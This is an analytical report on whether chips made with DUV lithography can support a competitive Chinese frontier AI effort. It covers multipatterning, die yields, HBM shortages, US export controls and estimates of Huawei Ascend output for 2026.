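# Whether chips made without EUV lithography are enough for a competitive Chinese frontier AI effort

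## The machines, the chips and the export controls

The world's leading chipmakers use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of their most advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, so they print their advanced chips with the previous generation of tools, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The two most important firms here are Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, which makes chips that other firms design.

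Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, need very large numbers of AI chips to build and run their models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of both these chips and the tools for making them. Chinese developers are left with three sources of computing power: chips made in China entirely from Chinese parts, chips that Huawei and others assemble in China with some foreign parts, and foreign chips that they can buy, smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. Only the chips made entirely from Chinese parts reliably show what DUV lithography can do for China, but figures for Huawei's output can also include chips with foreign parts.

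### Printing one layer

A chip is a sliver of silicon with billions of transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more layers of wiring above them. The factory builds these layers one at a time on a wafer, a silicon disc about 30 cm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a film that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto the film from a mask, the master copy of that pattern. The factory washes away the parts of the film that the light has changed, etches the material beneath the openings, strips off the remaining film and starts the next layer. The machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time. Each rectangle is about 850 mm², and a die, a single piece of silicon in a chip, normally can't be larger than that.

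How fine a pattern one exposure can print depends mainly on the light. Engineers use this relation:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines, and the half-pitch is half of that, roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion"), which raises the NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, their half-pitch is 40 nm. The standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so with the same k₁ its half-pitch is about 11 nm.

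A 7 nm-class chip has wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, so a half-pitch of 20 nm. An EUV machine can print that in one exposure, but an immersion DUV machine cannot. EUV light has a shorter wavelength, but air and glass both absorb it, so the whole light path has to run through a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. This makes the machines very difficult to build, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them.

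### How SMIC gets below the limit of its tools

Chipmakers can get around the limit with multipatterning, which builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps. In its simplest form, the factory splits the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the lines in between. The second exposure has to be aligned to within a few nanometres, because misalignment makes some gaps too wide and others too narrow.

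Another method avoids most of that alignment problem. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin coating on their sides, and then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This turns an 80 nm pitch into a 40 nm pitch, and a second round brings it to 20 nm. A 7 nm-class chip needs one round for its wires and two for the silicon fins that form its transistors, which have a pitch of about 30 nm. Because the method makes only regular parallel lines, the factory must add further exposures to cut them into the shapes the circuit needs. Every added step takes machine time and can introduce defects.

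TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, launched its first 7 nm process in 2018 using only immersion DUV and adopted EUV afterwards. SMIC later took the same approach with its N+2 process, which became publicly known in 2023 through a Huawei phone. With its next process, N+3, SMIC went further without EUV than TSMC had. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that the firm's analysts took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found that SMIC had made it on N+3 with DUV tools.

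The choice of node name for N+3 is partly subjective. A name such as "7 nm" once referred to a length on the chip but is now a label for how densely a process packs transistors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power in AI, considers N+3 and the upcoming N+4 equivalent to a process between 5 and 7 nm, with about half the density of TSMC's leading process at any given time. Epoch AI thinks SMIC could reach higher densities with DUV, but only through more complex multipatterning, which would slow production and raise cost and risk.

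An AI chip is a larger die than a phone processor, though, and yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, falls steeply with size. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is about e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC doesn't publish a figure for D. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a value chosen only for illustration, a 100 mm² die (about the size of a phone processor) would yield 74%, a 400 mm² die 30%, and a 665 mm² die 14%. Real yields can be better because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, but yield still drops steeply as dies get larger.

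TechInsights concluded from that slope in March 2026 that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. This may prove right about cost, but it already looks too strong as a prediction that such chips wouldn't exist. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, has compute dies made on N+3, and that one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Each package still has two dies, but Huawei cut their size from about 665 mm² in the previous model to about 400 mm², probably to improve yield. The DUV process does therefore impose a limit, which Huawei has worked around by using less compute silicon in each package.

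### Logic and memory

An AI accelerator, which people loosely call a chip, is a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Stacks of memory beside them hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic dies. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected to the logic dies by thousands of very fine wires running through another slab of silicon underneath. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for instance, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

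Cheaper memory exists, but it delivers data more slowly, and memory bandwidth has become harder to obtain than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit precision doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

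How much slow memory limits a chip depends on the task. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory on many words at the same time, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and for every piece the chip must read parameters and stored intermediate results from memory again. A chip with slow memory spends much of that stage waiting for data.

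SMIC makes the logic dies, while China's HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, which has only begun to produce it in volume. An accelerator needs both, so the scarcer part limits how many can be assembled. Epoch AI considers HBM the scarcer part for Huawei in 2026. Huawei has responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has slower memory that is probably not HBM, and the 950DT gets the HBM.

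Imports have filled gaps in both logic and memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. It therefore depended little on DUV lithography in China and is not evidence of what SMIC can do.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of units. One H100e is 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in dense arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (FP8), the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950DT reaches about 1,000 TFLOPS in the same format, or about half an H100e, so a million of them would equal about 500,000 H100e.

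A "dense" speed figure leaves out the gain from skipping zeros. When at least two of every four numbers in a table are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip some of the work, which doubles their theoretical speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives the doubled figure, and comparing that with a dense figure for a Huawei chip overstates the H100's relative speed by a factor of two.

Comparisons between chips also depend on the number format. A chip can process 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones, and newer chips are designed to take advantage of this. One way to put different formats on a single scale is to multiply the speed by the number of bits, which gives total processing performance (TPP). US export rules use this measure, and Epoch AI bases its H100e figures on it. The H100 runs at 1,979 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 runs at 13,500 TFLOPS with 4-bit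 numbers, so its TPP is 54,000, or 3.4 H100e. Its score would be lower if only 8-bit arithmetic were counted. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparisons across formats for this reason. A popular estimate of Nvidia's progress that mixes formats gives a rate nearly double theirs.

| Accelerator | Peak speed, TFLOPS | H100e | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1.0 | 3.35 |
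| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The H100e measure leaves out memory bandwidth, among other things. The two Ascend versions in the table have the same compute dies and the same H100e value, but one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other, so they would perform very differently in decode. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100.

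The H100e count also omits networking. A large job runs on many chips that must constantly exchange results, but a thousand H100e counts the same whether or not fast links join the chips. This omission may understate Huawei's systems, because its CloudMatrix joins 384 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's current rack joins 72. However, the larger network needs more switches and optical parts, which consume power and fail.

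Software also determines what share of a chip's peak speed a real job gets, which is called utilisation. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's, CANN, and Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips probably achieve less in practice than their H100e value implies. An H100e total for Chinese chips is best read as an upper limit for arithmetic-heavy work, and it is somewhat uncertain how far below it the real figure lies.

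### What developers do with the chips

To train a model, a developer runs a huge body of text and other data through it and adjusts its parameters after each batch, for weeks or months. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. One H100e at 40% utilisation performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips working on the same job, so slow links or a failed part can leave other chips idle.

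Developers run research experiments before and during the big training run, testing model designs, data mixtures and training methods at smaller scale. Most of what they try never reaches a product. Each experiment may need few chips, and different experiments can run in different places, so a scattered or mixed stock of hardware is less of a problem for this work than for one giant run. The experiments still take computing power away from the developer's other work.

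Inference means running a finished model to produce output. Demand for it grows with the number of users and the length of the model's answers, and the work splits easily into separate jobs. The distinction between inference and training has become less clear, because developers now have models generate many attempted solutions during training and reward the good ones. A country could have enough chips for one of these uses but too few for all of them together.

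### The export controls in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules. Its reach extends well beyond American factories, since US law also claims authority over certain foreign goods that manufacturers make with American technology, software or tools. BIS describes the rules of 2022 and 2023 as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make them. In order, the controls are these:

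- No licence for the sale of an EUV machine to China is publicly known, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese companies lack access to EUV and, to a large extent, to immersion DUV machines as well.
- On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and on the equipment for making them, with publication following on 13 October, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
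- On 17 October 2023 BIS released two more rules, one that revised the performance limits for chips and another, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), that added further chipmaking tools.
- On 2 December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect and brought HBM under control, though exporters had until 31 December to comply with that part.
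- On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) recounts, that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and from 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales with case-by-case review.
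- On 19 November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the agency had announced on 15 November and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, filed for public inspection on the 16th, took effect and extended the controls to chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

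## Choosing what would count as enough

People can agree on how many chips China has and still disagree about whether that is enough, because they have different jobs in mind. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that China can probably already assemble as many chips as the biggest American training runs use. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was much gloomier in January 2026, telling a Beijing conference that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, *Stretched thin*, 2026). Both could be right, because Harithas is considering one very large job that uses chips from several sources, while Lin has to serve customers every day.

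People who want the United States to stay ahead are often no more precise. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian thinks the implicit one is "the larger, the better".

### Three standards

Most claims about whether China has enough chips fit one of these standards:

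- One frontier model: at least one Chinese developer can train a model of current frontier size.
- Keeping pace: a Chinese developer can also run the research experiments behind its next model, and train a new and larger one each generation.
- Serving users: Chinese firms can run good models for very many people, at home and abroad, without turning customers away.

In a June 2026 Hudson Institute text, David Feith names all these uses together when he argues that computing power will probably decide the contest. But the uses need different amounts of computing power, so a country could have enough for one but not for another.

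Training one model is the easiest standard to define. Besides pre-training on a huge body of text, training now includes a lot of post-training, such as rewarding the model's good attempts at problems. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined computing power. Pre-training's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5% to 55%. A Chinese developer that matched only the pre-training of an American model would therefore have matched a small part of the work.

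Keeping pace takes much more, because AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A developer may also manage one large run and then take too long over the next. Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times. The person said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

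Moonshot would still be training large models in that case, so it might meet the one-model standard. But if its rivals kept releasing models every six months and every release brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with each release. This is one anonymous account of a firm that relies heavily on overseas providers, so the problem may be less severe for the industry as a whole.

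Serving users depends on total capacity. Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies. Among the largest services, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

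Chinese models can spread abroad even if Chinese firms lack the capacity to serve them there, because many Chinese developers release open weights, which anyone can download and run. A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own servers, for example, uses none of China's chips. But the developer earns little this way. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, which leaves them with less money for the next model.

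### Whose chips, how late and at what cost

Each standard needs two answers, one for Chinese-made chips alone and one with foreign chips added. The difference is large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Legal purchases add to that share. A strong Chinese model is therefore evidence of what its developer can do with this mix of hardware, but only weak evidence about chips made with DUV lithography. DeepSeek, for instance, explored using Huawei's processors for training but has so far kept to Nvidia's, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*.

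The answer also depends on how much lag is acceptable. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. A company that wants a cheap customer-service agent may be happy with a model nine months behind. But David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said of the American lead that "every month counts", and anyone who agrees with him would consider a nine-month lag a serious failure for China.

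Low yields also make each working chip more expensive, and a slower chip usually needs more electricity for the same job. Creative Strategies expects China to accept higher power use and lower performance per chip in return for more control over its supply. That may be a reasonable trade for a government, but a startup has to raise the money. Less visibly, other firms have to give up work when one developer takes the chips.

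### Gathering chips for one developer

Harithas bases his argument on this kind of concentration. Using data from SemiAnalysis, he forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million.

| Country | Accelerators counted | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI labs and the largest cloud companies | 13.26 |
| United States | Other commercial data centres | 1.05 |
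| China | Nvidia A800 and H800, sold before the 2023 ban | 0.79 |
| China | Nvidia H20 and B20, 2024–2025 | 1.90 |
| China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, 2024–2025 | 1.90 |

These figures count chips, not H100e, and Harithas notes that the gap in computing power is wider. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled and rented chips. More than half of the chips in it are Nvidia's, so it does not show how many chips China can make.

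The figure for Huawei also looks too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists Huawei's reported 2025 target as 400,000 of the same two models. To reach 1.9 million over two years, Huawei would have had to ship about 1.5 million in 2024. A later estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is more useful because it measures computing power and includes smuggled and rented chips. It puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

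Errors in the total have a limited effect on Harithas's case, though, because he thinks the important question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer to match the American ones, not how many chips it has overall. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require a country to have as many weapons as its rival. He takes xAI's site in Memphis, with about 100,000 chips, as the largest American effort of the time. He thinks China could match that, and possibly keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. By his count, 100,000 chips is about 2% of China's stock and 500,000 is about 11%.

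A simple calculation supports him on the value of concentration. Suppose ten developers have 20,000 H100e each. At 40% utilisation, each would need almost two years to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a size chosen only for illustration. All 200,000 H100e together would need about ten weeks at the same utilisation. Few developers would start a two-year run, since better methods and faster chips would probably overtake it before the end. So whether the country could in practice train this model depends on how its chips are divided as well as how many it has.

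It is harder to say whether China could bring the chips together. Epoch AI judged Huawei's supply in 2025 insufficient for training at the frontier, partly because many developers shared it and the chips tended to have defects. Harithas points to a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country. But this pooled capacity is not a single cluster, and he accepts that training across separate data centres would need breakthroughs in method. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing to build AGI, found no sign of a national effort to centralise resources for it.

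Counting chips also makes the target look closer than it is. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B300s is equivalent to about 340,000 H100e, and matching that total would take about 680,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. Mint reports that Huawei will probably make only a few hundred thousand of those in 2026. Harithas limits his argument to the near term. He expects that, if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and that a patchwork of hardware from different sources would then "hit a wall".

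### What the other firms lose

DeepSeek's plans give an idea of how many chips one developer can use. It wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100e, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei could take more than a year to fill that order, partly because it has other customers, and it could deliver faster only by making them wait.

A long wait would be dangerous for some Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other sources of income and get priority for the best domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax must keep releasing new models to raise money, and an analyst at Morningstar, a financial-services firm, called stalling "an existential risk" for companies like these. If they failed, China might also lose useful ideas. Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of computing power pushes developers to try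 risky methods that could greatly reduce how much they need, and a single national champion would probably try fewer of these methods than several competing labs.

Concentrating chips in one firm does little to increase inference capacity. Ten firms with 20,000 H100e each can answer roughly as many questions as one firm with 200,000, because inference is easily split across clusters. If the single firm spends ten weeks training on its cluster, it can't use those chips to serve customers during that time. It could return them to inference afterwards, but a developer that wants to keep pace will need many of them for experiments. DeepSeek currently plans to use its Inner Mongolian chips for running models, not training them, so even a very large cluster owned by one developer may not increase the size of its training runs.

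### Aims other than the largest model

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that China's government is aiming for the largest model. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI isn't their goal. He said China is running several AI races, and its industry puts more weight on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. If only computing power and a race to AGI mattered, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

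Efficiency work aims to get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. Developers also store a model's numbers in fewer bits, sometimes only four, so that it needs less memory. To encourage adoption, they give their models away, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In physical products, the Chinese robot maker Unitree announced that it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

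If these are China's aims, then failing to train the largest model matters less. But wide adoption still takes chips, because daily use of AI requires a steady supply of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter American controls would widen the gap in adoption in the short term. Lin's complaint about delivery demands also suggests that adoption depends on chips. Chan's account therefore makes the service standard more important. Efficient models reduce the demand for computing power, especially if they are small enough to run on a phone or in a car. But American developers can use the same techniques, and Chan notes that they are also moving to 4-bit formats.

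It is also unclear how freely China chose these aims. *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings essay in which Chan made a similar case in March, attributes them partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips and less money. Alibaba, for example, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A developer that can't get 100,000 chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency, so we can't infer much from that work about what it would do with the chips.

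There are signs that the leading labs would use more computing power for training if they could get it. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent capacity in Europe. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, on his route to AGI, and adds that he is far from the only person in China talking about it. Chan himself says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to reach AGI. So his description of the government's priorities can be accurate without applying to the labs trying to compete at the frontier.

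Chan expects more and better domestic chips to let China's AI industry "continue making progress" despite the export controls. An industry can progress every year and still fall further behind, so his forecast could come true even if Chinese-made chips met none of the three standards.

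## Estimating how much computing power China's DUV lines deliver

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so analysts have to reconstruct China's output from the production chain. They estimate how many wafers SMIC processes, how many dies fit on each wafer and how many of those dies work. Then they subtract packaging losses and check whether there is enough memory for the remaining dies. Finally, they convert the resulting number of finished accelerators into H100e using each chip's peak speed.

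Three Huawei chips matter for 2026:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² |
| Peak speed, TFLOPS | About 780 (16-bit) | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1,000 (8-bit) |
| H100e | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

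Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts a 384-chip CloudMatrix at roughly 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 780 TFLOPS per 910C. The chip has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which is 989 TFLOPS. By this measure, Huawei's new chips are slower than the one they replace. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* found the same decline in Huawei's public roadmap. The decline is less surprising once we count how many chips each wafer yields.

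### From wafers to working dies

Epoch AI assumes, for the sake of argument, that 70% of the dies work for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. Nobody outside SMIC can check that figure, so this example is only illustrative. Under the exponential yield formula, a 70% yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die, 18% for 665 mm² and 12% for 800 mm².

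A wafer with a diameter d of 300 mm has the area of about 177 dies of 400 mm², but rectangles don't fill a circle, and the ones that hang over the edge are useless. A common approximation subtracts them:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

At a die area of 400 mm², a wafer holds 143 dies, of which about 50 work. Each Ascend 950 needs two working dies, so one wafer supplies about 25 chips, or about 12.6 H100 equivalents.

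The same calculation for the 910C gives 80 dies per wafer, of which only 14 work. That is enough for seven chips, or about 5.6 H100e. Huawei's smaller dies therefore more than double the computing power from each wafer, even though each finished chip is slower. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes Chinese designers using smaller dies and advanced packaging to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

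In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They consider 20,000 wafers a month the most that Ascend production would require, and write that this would give millions of dies a month. Even with no defects, 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, which is consistent with millions of dies a year but not millions a month.

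At 25 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 6 million Ascend 950s a year, or 3 million H100e. If Huawei lost a fifth of the chips in packaging, it would still have 4.8 million Ascend 950s. But Epoch AI estimates only about 1.07 million chips of this type for 2026. Making those would take around 3,600 wafers a month, about 6% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have. This gap is the main reason to think that something other than DUV logic is limiting Huawei's output.

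### What could make logic the limit after all

The wide gap between 6 million and 1.07 million rests partly on generous assumptions. The table shows how far the output from 20,000 wafers a month falls under less generous ones.

| Assumption | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|
| 35% yield, no packaging losses | 6.0 million |
| A fifth lost in packaging | 4.8 million |
| Phone chips take half the wafers | 3.0 million |
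| 16% yield | 2.8 million |
| All three changes together | 1.1 million |

The 16% is based on *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025), which cites estimates of 5% to 20% for the yield of Ascend chips. These estimates probably refer to the larger dies that Huawei was using at the time, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's assumption of 35%. If 5% of 665 mm² dies work, the formula gives a yield of 16% for a 400 mm² die, and if 20% work, it gives 38%. Epoch AI's assumption is within this range, but near the optimistic end.

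Yields on N+3 could be lower, though. The 70% assumption is for the Kirin 9020, while SMIC makes its successor, the 9030, on N+3, and more multipatterning can cause more defects. If only 5% of the 400 mm² dies worked, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 860,000 chips a year, and logic would be the limit even if nothing else went wrong.

Phone chips compete with Ascend AI chips for the same production lines. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because smaller phone processors made better business sense. At 70% yield, one wafer provides about 320 working Kirin dies, so a hypothetical 40 million phones a year would use around 10,000 wafers a month.

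SMIC could spare that many wafers if it makes 60,000 a month, but its capacity is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. This implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. If SMIC makes only 20,000, phones could take half of its output at these nodes.

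JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A slow production line can still deliver the same number of chips each month once it is full, but chips from any added capacity arrive much later. A wafer started in May 2026 will not become a finished accelerator until 2027. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026. Even if SMIC achieves that, its average output for the year will be well below its December rate.

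No single change in the table would make logic the limit, but together they cut output to about the number of chips that Epoch AI expects. However, other evidence that doesn't depend on wafer calculations also supports the case for a memory shortage. In trade talks, China asked American officials to relax the controls on HBM and, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Huawei also designed a version of its main chip that can probably work without HBM, though with less bandwidth. It would have had less reason to do this if logic dies were the scarce part.

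### Why China makes so little HBM

China has plenty of ordinary memory capacity. CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but Wang, Xie and Patel estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that only about 5,000 went to HBM. They expect HBM to take 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as one made into HBM, and a worldwide shortage has raised memory prices so much that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Its stock-market listing prospectus includes no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM, because China's AI chipmakers need it.

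HBM is also hard to make. CXMT has to produce memory dies that meet stricter requirements than usual, then thin, stack and bond them without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for the dies and 70% for the eight-layer stacks, for a combined yield of about 25%. A failed stack usually wastes all the good dies in it.

Taller stacks lower the yield further. If each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, 70% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would. This may be why Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026. That version needs only eight-layer stacks, while the 144 GB version probably needs twelve.

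Since Wang and colleagues wrote in June, CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which is more advanced than the HBM3 it had been struggling with, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By late November several Chinese chip designers had received samples, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, and CXMT planned limited production by the end of the year. But yields were only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

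That casts doubt on forecasts that count on Chinese HBM in 2026. Epoch AI expects 240,000 Ascend 950DTs to use it. Each has four stacks, so Huawei would need about 960,000 good stacks even if it lost none in packaging. Patel and colleagues had predicted about 2 million stacks. Some of the supply is supposed to come from XMC, a smaller company that has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there.

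The 950PR raises the opposite possibility, that China's HBM supply is far larger than analysts believe. That would be so if the chip's memory were true HBM from a Chinese factory. Huawei calls the memory a kind of HBM and says it designed it in-house, but hasn't named the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, because the chip has only half the 910C's bandwidth. In a photo said to show the 950PR, the memory also sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI is probably right, but a proper teardown would settle the matter.

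### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory. It calculates how many chips each source of memory could support, assigns each source to the Ascend version it fits, and adds up the results. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The H100e figures in the table are its chip counts multiplied by the speeds given above, then rounded.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
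|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

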